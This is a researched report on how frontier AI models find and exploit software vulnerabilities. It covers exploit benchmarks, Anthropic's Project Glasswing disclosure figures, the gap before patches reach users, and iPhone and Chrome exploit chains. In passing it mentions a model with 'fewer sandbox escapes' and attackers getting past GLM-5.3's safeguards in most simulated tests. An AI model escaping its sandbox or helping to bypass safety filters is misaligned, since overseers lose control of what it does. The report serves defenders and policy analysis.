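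Giving the models more time widened the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. With six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still building new ones well after two hours.

The scores reflect early stopping and refusals as well as ability. Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

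### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index covered about fifteen tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the rise in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model this good was expected around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

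The two models performed about equally in some early comparisons. Epoch AI explains that some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

The index mostly measures exploit building, so the seven months are weak evidence about finding flaws. To study flaw finding, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than greater skill at it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false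 alarms and judging severity better.

Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, which Epoch AI also took as a sign that earlier tools had already found the flaws it could find. Others later found more flaws in the same code, which undermines that inference but doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws.

### How quickly rivals caught up

OpenAI caught up within months and then moved ahead. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except for Mythos 5.1's ExploitBench result, which comes from Anthropic's system card. The range covers runs without and with prompts telling the model to keep trying.

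| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 74% to 79% | 30.4% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in use by July, exploited at least 260 of ExploitGym's flaws. The seven models tested in May together exploited 239, even with longer runs for two of them. OpenAI set no time limit for its models, but it says they are fast enough that this makes little difference.

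Other developers caught up too. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level by September, and Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index in October. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

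Old flaws are easier to exploit than new ones, because a model may have seen descriptions of them in training. For this reason, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score on the original test, scored 39% on this version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when the limit on rounds interfered less. Some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable at all, so nobody knows how close 39% is to the highest possible score.

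GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original ExploitBench and more than three times as high on the recent flaws. A test can thus understate the leading model's advantage when that model is already close to the maximum score.

A test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category.

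### What a lead in exploitation is worth

To repair a flaw, a defender needs to understand the mistake but not how to exploit it. Mozilla, for example, generally repairs flaws without building exploits for them. Once the repair is running on users' machines, an attacker's skill at exploiting that flaw no longer matters.

So a lead in exploitation matters only for flaws that the defender hasn't repaired. The expected number of usable exploits is

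number of unrepaired flaws the attacker finds × chance of exploiting each one.

If defenders find and repair everything the attacker can find, the first factor is zero and the second doesn't matter. Otherwise, the second can matter a lot. In the worked example from the first section, the strong model found about 194 flaws that the weak one had missed. If those flaws resembled the ones in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview would turn about ten of them into working exploits with the protections on. GPT-5.5 would manage four or five, and Opus 4.6 probably none.

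Even one extra exploit can be valuable. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. Its simulated thefts came to $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model's, largely because every other model failed to exploit at least one contract.

Skill at building exploits also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious, which saves people from checking false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. The model was also good at judging severity. Carlini and colleagues found that human experts who reviewed 198 of its reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

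A defender with a weaker model may also put repairs in the wrong order. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged ExploitGym's flaws unexploitable, and they exploited only 7 and 12 of them, respectively, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. A defender who postponed repairing every flaw that Opus 4.7 judged unexploitable would probably have left many that Mythos Preview could exploit. Exploit tests are therefore useful for deciding which flaws to repair sooner, but unreliable for deciding which can wait. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the virtual machine flaw is likewise a poor reason to delay repairing it, since a later model may succeed.

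Rating flaws one at a time can also understate the harm that several minor flaws can do together. For example, one flaw may reveal where a program keeps its data, which does little harm alone. Another may let an attacker overwrite memory, but only at a known address. An attacker who uses both may be able to take over the program. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine low-severity flaws into a high-severity exploit. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit in which the model combined four flaws and escaped two sandboxes.

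Ten flaws that reveal addresses and ten that overwrite memory can form up to 100 pairs. If the defender repairs nine of the flaws that reveal addresses, up to ten pairs remain. Repairing the tenth leaves none, even though all ten overwriting flaws are still there. A defender who can see which minor flaws an attacker could combine can therefore stop many attacks with a few repairs, but a defender who misses this may leave them all in place because each has a low rating.

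When AI companies decide what to release, they rely partly on the difference between repairing flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, to find flaws in source code, but blocks exploit building. At launch, GPT-6 Astra helped find and patch flaws but refused to write exploits for them. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's standard filters on, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit.

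These restrictions keep the more dangerous ability from most attackers while letting defenders find flaws to repair. They also prevent defenders without special access from using exploits to confirm flaws or discover how minor ones combine. Both companies loosen the restrictions for approved organisations. The restrictions apply only to customers, so they don't stop a developer, or anyone who has stolen its model, from using both abilities.

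## Project Glasswing: flaws found but not yet repaired

Many of the flaws that AI finds go unrepaired for months, which leaves them open to attack. The best public record of what happens to these flaws comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). There were about 50 partners at first. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

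The partners mainly search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. But outsiders cannot see how many of these flaws the partners have repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own code quietly, and that those repairs do not appear in the programme's public figures.

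Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. It had searched more than 1,000 by May, and it publishes a running count of what happens to its findings.

### From candidate to repair

The table shows the count that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
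| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Because 63% of the reports skipped the outside review, the reported flaws are not a subset of the reviewed ones. Anthropic sent these unreviewed reports straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all findings, and warns that they may include false positives. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not led to a report. Some repeat known bugs, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

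The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates, prioritizing the most serious, and confirmed 94% of those. The rate may be lower for the rest. The 94% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer will not fix.

The 12% figure should rise. Anthropic sent more than half of the reports after early September, so many maintainers had only weeks to respond before the count. Others repair flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can count those repairs only after finding them. But a repair counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

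The older reports are a fairer test. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 1,596 reports sent by late May. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws in that group, 61% of the group had no known repair more than five months later. The share would be somewhat lower if some early reports were duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its totals.

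Slow repair can matter more than a difference between models. In the worked example from the first section, the owner repaired all 691 flaws that the weak model found, which left the strong model about 194 to use. If the owner repairs only a share r of them, the strong model can also use the unrepaired part of the 660.5 flaws that both models find:

193.5 + (1 − r) × 660.5.

With r at 12%, the strong attacker would have about 775 usable flaws. An attacker with only the defender's weak model would have about 608, if that model found the same flaws again. Until the owner repairs about 71% of the weak model's finds, more of the strong attacker's usable flaws come from slow repair than from its better model.

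### VulnCheck's criticisms

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the programme much more harshly than Anthropic does. It counts 217 repairs, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By that count, maintainers repaired only 15 more flaws between early September and November. Anthropic's total of known repairs, which KIberblick considers the relevant one, rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. That increase is still small compared with the about 2,800 reports Anthropic sent in those two months.

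VulnCheck also notes that the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck is therefore wrong to read the increase as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier analysis, gives better evidence of overlap. It found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then listed 202 repaired flaws, so the 18 would be about 9% of those. One was an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. The true overlap is probably higher, because Garrity could check only findings with public details, and other searchers may have found flaws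 that nobody had yet repaired.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers' ratings mostly come from published advisories, so these findings may not be typical. But the outside firms also often disagreed with the model. By May they had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%. In Anthropic's first 198 reviewed reports, experts had given the same rating as the model 89% of the time. If nearly every finding is rated high or critical, maintainers cannot use the rating to decide what to repair first.

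VulnCheck also argues that attackers have used few of these flaws. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3%, roughly the same as the rate for all flaws. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Garrity concludes that, so far, leading AI models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

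The low rate is good news about the flaws that defenders found and published, but it is weak evidence about those they missed. If an attacker finds a flaw that nobody else knows about and exploits it undetected, it isn't counted. Attackers may also exploit some of the 1,061 later. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

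### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

Anthropic says people have become the bottleneck in repairing flaws. Someone at an outside firm has to reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the flaw, design a repair and release it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

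The figures support this explanation. Between late May and early November, the list of candidates grew by about 15,000, but Anthropic sent only about 3,500 more reports. In June, Garrity estimated that working through the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the early pace, and the backlog has grown since then.

Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview. When Anthropic published that average in May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average makes repair look faster than it was because it can only cover flaws already repaired, which leaves out the slowest repairs.

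Organisations seem to repair flaws much faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. Neither figure comes with the number of flaws found, so the share repaired is unknown. But owners can skip outside review and the wait for a volunteer, which suggests that coordination causes much of the delay in open-source projects.

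Anthropic's answer for open-source projects is OSS Scanner, the service that found curl's most serious flaw in three years. Projects that join receive findings directly and check them themselves, which shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the work to the maintainers. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By November, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225. Maintainers had therefore probably received well over a thousand duplicate reports.

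Checking findings more thoroughly before reporting them may help get more flaws repaired. KIberblick runs its own small search service, verifies each finding and sends the maintainer reproducible evidence. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. However, a service this small does not strain anyone's capacity, so the result may not hold for thousands of reports.

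### Attacks built from published repairs

During the patch gap, a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is while users are still running the old version.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could exploit such flaws. They gave the models 18 repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two, and Opus 4.6 for one. Mozilla had published these repairs a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. The models attacked only the engine, not the whole browser, so the exploits could not have taken over a user's computer on their own.

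In a more realistic study in October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, who had only the open-weight GLM-5.3, some basic tools and the information that was public on the day of each release. To succeed, an attack had to work against the whole browser and read a file on the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 had to identify which published changes were security repairs, since Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements. It had 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours.

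GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Mozilla was searching its code with leading models at the time, and GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind them. This gap mattered less because the published repairs revealed where the flaws were. So an attacker with a weaker model can beat a defender with a stronger one if the defender is slow to get repairs to users.

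To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 also needed a flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model found one in every attempt. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with models stronger than GLM-5.3 for about half a year, but the flaw was still there. Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159, which should make similar attacks harder.

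The $1,000 is only the cost of the final attack. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They did not try to lure real victims or avoid detection, which would take a criminal further effort. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome without success, but do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

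Withholding source code gives limited protection. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 21 repairs to the Windows kernel as Microsoft ships them, without readable source code. Mythos Preview used eight of them to gain complete control of the machine, at about $2,000 each, and no weaker Claude model succeeded with any. Microsoft had rated one of the eight flaws unlikely to be exploited. With Microsoft's managed update service, a repair typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices, and the devices do not have to restart until day 11.

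### How long a head start has to be

A head start protects users from a flaw if defenders can find it, repair it and deliver the repair before rivals have a model that can find it too:

head start > time to find + time to repair + time to deliver.

GLM-5.3 was released in August, at most 146 days after Glasswing launched. Fasano and colleagues treat its release as the end of the head start, because GLM-5.3 is similarly good at building exploits and attackers could get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The 150 organisations added in June had a head start of at most 90 days.

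The table compares two timetables with these head starts. The fast one uses Anthropic's two-week average for repairs, Firefox's 19 days before release and another week for users to install the update. The slow one uses the full periods customary in the industry: 90 days to produce a repair and about 45 for users to install it before the details become public.

| | Fast timetable | Full customary periods |
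|---|---|---|
| Repair | 14 days | 90 days |
| Delivery to users | 26 days | 45 days |
| Total | 40 days | 135 days |
| Time left for searching, April partners | 106 days | 11 days |
| Time left for searching, June partners | 50 days | None |

If a company works at the fast pace, a five-month head start is enough to protect users from most of the flaws it finds. At the customary pace, the same head start protects them only from flaws found in the first week and a half. Many open-source projects were even slower, since most of the flaws reported by late May were probably still unrepaired in November. These projects would need a much longer head start than the four to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed on cyber tasks.

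The delivery stage is dangerous even when defenders have a long head start. Once a repair is public, an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit a flaw whose location is known. GLM-5.3 could do that in 12 to 48 hours. A better search model for defenders does not shorten this stage, and it may increase the risk by leading to more public repairs that attackers can study.

If the attacker has the strongest model, the defender has no head start, because it cannot begin to repair a flaw until it gets a model that can find the flaw. With a six-month lag, the attacker could use the flaw for more than seven months under the fast timetable and more than ten under the slow one, not counting the time the defender needs for its search. Faster repair therefore limits the damage the attacker can do, but the attacker can still use the flaw for at least as long as the lag.

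### Faster releases

Mozilla has shortened the delivery stage by releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly and, since September, main versions every two weeks instead of once a month (Sneddon, 2026, *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*).

In a simple model, developers publish repairs at random times, each repair goes out with the next release, and releases come every d days. If an attacker needs T days to build an exploit from a published repair, and T is less than d, the attacker finishes before the release for a fraction (d − T)/d of repairs. Averaged over all repairs, users are exposed for (d − T)²/(2d) days.

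| Days between releases | Repairs exploitable before release, if an attack takes 2 days | Average exposure | Repairs exploitable before release, if an attack takes 12 hours | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 93% | 12.1 days | 98% | 13.5 days |
| 14 | 86% | 5.1 days | 96% | 6.5 days |
| 7 | 71% | 1.8 days | 93% | 3.0 days |
| 2 | 0% | 0 days | 75% | 0.6 days |

If an attacker needs two days, going from monthly to weekly releases cuts the average exposure by 85%. But the attacker can still exploit most of the flaws before their repairs ship, and needs only one exploit to work. This fits Epoch AI's results, in which GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions even though they came out about a week apart on average, under the faster schedule. Nobody has published a new median to compare with the earlier 19 days, so how much the real gap has shrunk is unknown. Users also remain exposed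 until they install the release.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the release. They also advise against publishing repairs together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Keeping repairs private will be difficult for an open-source project that usually develops in public. The Windows results suggest that attackers can also read repairs in closed software once they ship.

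### Automated repair

AI can also write the repairs. The 2,100 flaws that businesses repaired with Opus 4.7 are the best evidence that this speeds up the work when the owner controls the code. There is less evidence that it helps volunteers. OpenAI sent Linux maintainers proposed patches for the kernel flaws it found, but the maintainers had merged fixes for only 61 of the 948 flaws by the end of its ten-day study. Ten days is a short time, but a person still has to check that each AI-written patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

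Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner. If they can't keep up, it could also give attackers details of flaws that haven't been fixed.

Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect AI to find and repair flaws automatically in the long run. But over the next two to three years, they expect a gap between when attackers start automating their work and when defenders begin to benefit from AI. The security firm Dream has already seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and use it against government customers. Many organisations take longer than that to approve an update.

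Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects defenders to have the advantage in new software, because developers can have AI find and repair flaws before release. Older devices are harder to protect. Many internet-connected appliances have no security team, and some cannot accept updates. Medical devices and factory equipment may have to wait for scheduled maintenance to get repairs. If such a device shares code with a program that is still maintained, each repair to that program can show attackers a flaw that remains in the device.

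## iPhones and Chrome: successful attacks on heavily defended products

Apple and Google employ some of the best security researchers in the world and can send a fix to most users within weeks, whereas an old appliance may get no updates at all. A few small teams still break into these companies' phones and browsers. If they succeed because they are slightly more skilled than the defenders, an attacker with a slightly stronger AI model might be able to do the same.

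### FORCEDENTRY and Operation Triangulation

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, found traces of an unknown attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone and named it FORCEDENTRY. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. The attack arrived through iMessage and worked without the victim tapping anything. It began by exploiting a memory error in the code for an old image format that office scanners use. The attackers then used the format's simple operations for combining images to build a small working computer in the phone's memory, which carried out the next steps.

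Apple had added a sandbox for incoming messages a year earlier, but the phone decoded these images outside it. Apple fixed the flaw within a week of Citizen Lab's report, but by then the attack had been in use for at least seven months.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered Operation Triangulation in 2023 when it noticed strange traffic from iPhones on its own office network. The attackers had sent Kaspersky employees invisible iMessage attachments that set off a chain of four zero-days. One relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips, which Apple's own software did not use, to get around the protection of the kernel's memory. Kaspersky suspected that engineers had included the feature for testing, and could not explain how the attackers knew about it. The version Kaspersky analysed worked on iPhones up to iOS 16.2, released in December 2022, but the oldest traces of infection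 dated from 2019.

A defender could not have found that hardware feature by having a model read the phone's software, because none of the software used it. The attackers' advantage there came from knowing about the feature, not from searching the same code better.

### Coruna and DarkSword

In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, captured two more sets of iPhone exploits. Its report *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete chains. Together they cover iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Taking over one phone usually required four or five exploits.

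Five of the 23 exploits break into the browser, and each later one starts working at the version where Apple's fix stopped the one before. Covering those roughly four years therefore took a new browser exploit about every ten months. The developers may have built some of them later from published fixes, so the kit does not prove that they could always attack the newest iPhones.

A customer of a surveillance company was using Coruna in February 2025. That summer, suspected Russian spies placed it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google got the whole kit from these sites and learned its name because the criminals had once posted a debug version. Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws almost two years earlier, so the criminals depended on people who had not updated their iPhones. In March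 2026, Apple released more updates for iPhones too old to run the latest iOS, according to 9to5Mac.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second set of exploits, which attacks iOS 18.4 to 18.7. The set covers six flaws but uses only five against any one phone, because two of the six are alternative ways into the browser. Attackers used three of the six as zero-days. The set's users included the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna and customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company.

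Fixing any flaw that the whole chain depends on stops the attack. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* reports that Apple fixed two kernel flaws in November 2025, the month Google first saw DarkSword. Every version of the chain that Google found needed both flaws, so a phone with that update was safe from the chain, even though Apple did not fix the last of the three zero-days until February 2026. DarkSword may have worked on fully updated phones before November, since Google found signs that the developers had written part of it months earlier.

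| Attack | Flaws used against one phone | Known targets | Known use | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | At least two | Activists | February to September 2021 | Citizen Lab examined a victim's phone |
| Triangulation | Four | Kaspersky employees and others | 2019 to 2023, perhaps with different flaws | Kaspersky noticed strange network traffic |
| Coruna | Usually four or five | A surveillance customer's targets, then visitors to Ukrainian and fake finance sites | February to December 2025, on outdated phones | Google captured it from websites |
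| DarkSword | Five | People in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine | November 2025 to March 2026 | Google captured it from websites |

An exploit chain may take rare skill to build, but it can then pass to anyone who buys or finds a copy. The people who used these chains were often less skilled than the people who built them. One group's website sent DarkSword's exploit for iOS 18.7 to every iPhone that visited, whatever iOS version it was running. A week after researchers identified DarkSword, a version of it leaked onto the internet and more attackers began using it, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026).

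### How many zero-days attackers use

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give Google's latest yearly count of zero-days that attackers used.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phones only | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Business software and network equipment | – | 36 | 43 |

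SecurityWeek's *Google* reports that Microsoft's products accounted for 25 of the 90 in 2025, Google's for 11 and Apple's for 8. Browsers made up less than 10%, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022.

The rise in phone zero-days could have happened without phones becoming easier to attack. Several of the chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, and each flaw is counted separately, so 15 zero-days may represent only a handful of attacks. Researchers also recovered more whole chains than in earlier years, when they often found only part of one.

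Charrier and colleagues think the fall in browser attacks shows that stronger defences are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. The yearly total of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, while the share aimed at business products reached a record 48%. Half of those business zero-days were in security and networking products, and many such devices cannot run intrusion-detection software. Better browser defences may therefore have led some attackers to choose easier targets.

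Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days to particular kinds of attacker, including 18 to surveillance companies or their customers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. These companies can spread the cost of an exploit chain over many buyers.

That cost is high. 8kSec, a security company, estimates that developing one iPhone chain costs $1 million to $5 million, though it doesn't explain how it got that figure. Public offers are similar. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a chain that could take over an iPhone, and in October 2025 Apple doubled its top standard reward for reporting one to $2 million. These are advertised prices, not completed sales, but buyers wouldn't need to offer millions if working chains were plentiful. Old chains seem much easier to get. Google thinks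 Coruna's spread points to an active second-hand market.

### Chrome's 1,072 repairs

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, up from fewer than 47.

Chrome's defenders had already fuzzed it for years, paid outsiders to report flaws, and used language models since 2023, at first to improve the fuzzing. By 2025 an AI agent called Big Sleep was finding flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. Early in 2026 Google built a harness that used its Gemini models to search much more of the code. The harness found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. It would have let an attacker who controlled a web page's process read files on the user's computer. Fuzzers may have missed it because such an attack need not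 crash anything.

The earlier tools had therefore missed many flaws, even in a browser that many skilled people were attacking and defending. It is harder to say how many of these a better model found. Google also added other companies' models, including open-weight ones, gave the models Chrome's full history of changes and past flaws, and ran them over the code several times. Outsiders also sent more bug reports by March than in all of 2025. AI now drafts most of the repairs too, so part of the jump may come from fixing known flaws sooner. Google does not say how many of the 1,072 flaws an attacker could have used.

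In November 2025, Google's analysts discovered that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Security Affairs' *Google fixed the seventh Chrome zero-day in 2025* reports that the update fixing it also repaired another flaw in that engine, which Google's AI tool Big Sleep had found five weeks before the analysts reported the attack. This earlier AI tool was searching the right component but had not reported the flaw that the attackers used.

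### Whether attacks on Chrome fell

So far, the number of zero-days that attackers are known to have used against Chrome has not fallen. Google fixed eight in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google fixed the eighth of 2026 in November.

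There is slight evidence that exploited zero-days became less frequent after Google began finding more flaws itself. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* dates the rise in Google's own finds to mid-April, when an update credited Google with 16 flaws instead of the usual handful. Three weeks later the number was 100. Google fixed four of the year's exploited zero-days in the three and a half months before the rise and four in the seven and a half months after it, so the rate fell by about half. But eight events are too few to settle whether attacks declined. Even if attacks came at a constant rate, there would be a more than one-in-five chance that at least four of the eight fell in the early period.

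The count of attacks also responds slowly, because attackers may have saved flaws from before the searches, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. It can also depend on how quickly flaws are repaired. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exploited flaw that a researcher at Seoul National University reported on 6 August. Google rated it medium severity, paid $2,500 for it and shipped the repair on 8 September. Google has not said when the attacks began. If they began after the report, a faster repair could have prevented them.

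The searches are still finding flaws. The September update contained 230 security repairs, and the 1 December update contained another 229, 21 of them for flaws rated critical (Arntz, 2026, *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update*). Attackers are known to have used eight Chrome flaws in a year when Google repaired well over a thousand, so nearly all the repairs removed flaws that no known attacker was using. A defender can repair hundreds of flaws and still miss the few that matter to a particular team of attackers.

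### Defences that do not require finding each flaw

These attacks need chains mainly because of sandboxing. Charrier and colleagues found that every escape discovered in 2025 used a component of the operating system or hardware that the sandboxed process could still reach, and that none defeated the browser's sandbox in general.

Attackers often escape a browser's sandbox through graphics code, because web pages can send it complicated input and it runs with more privileges than the page. Several of December's critical fixes were in ANGLE, the component that Chrome uses to draw 3D graphics. Apple's browser, Safari, also uses ANGLE, and DarkSword used a flaw in it to escape the page's sandbox. A single flaw in shared code can therefore provide one step in attacks on both companies' products.

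Google's rule for Chrome is that code should never combine all three of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Charrier and colleagues describe a system service on Samsung phones that broke this rule. It scanned incoming pictures with a C++ library, outside any sandbox and without some standard protections. Attackers needed only one flaw, which Google's analysts call "quite shallow", to reach all the photos and videos on the phone. A heavily defended product can still be easy to attack if its maker has hardened some parts and neglected others. The defender would hardly have needed the strongest model to find a flaw that shallow.

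Memory-safe languages remove the unsafe part of the combination. Google is using Rust to replace parts of Chrome that have had many flaws, such as the code that reads images and fonts. Most of Chrome is still in C++, so Google is also adding checks that make memory errors there harder to exploit. It expects further checks of this kind to bring less benefit within a few years. Memory errors accounted for about 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, across all products, but they matter more in phones and browsers. Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* points out that the Trident chain, which the Pegasus spyware used, relied on three memory-safety flaws.

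Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, blocks many memory errors that nobody has found. The chip gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and every pointer carries the tag of the block it may use. If a program follows a pointer with the wrong tag, the phone stops the program. This blocks an overflow into a neighbouring block, and a use-after-free once the block has a new tag. With only 16 possible tags, a random guess would succeed about once in 16 attempts, but a wrong one crashes the program and may leave a trace for investigators.

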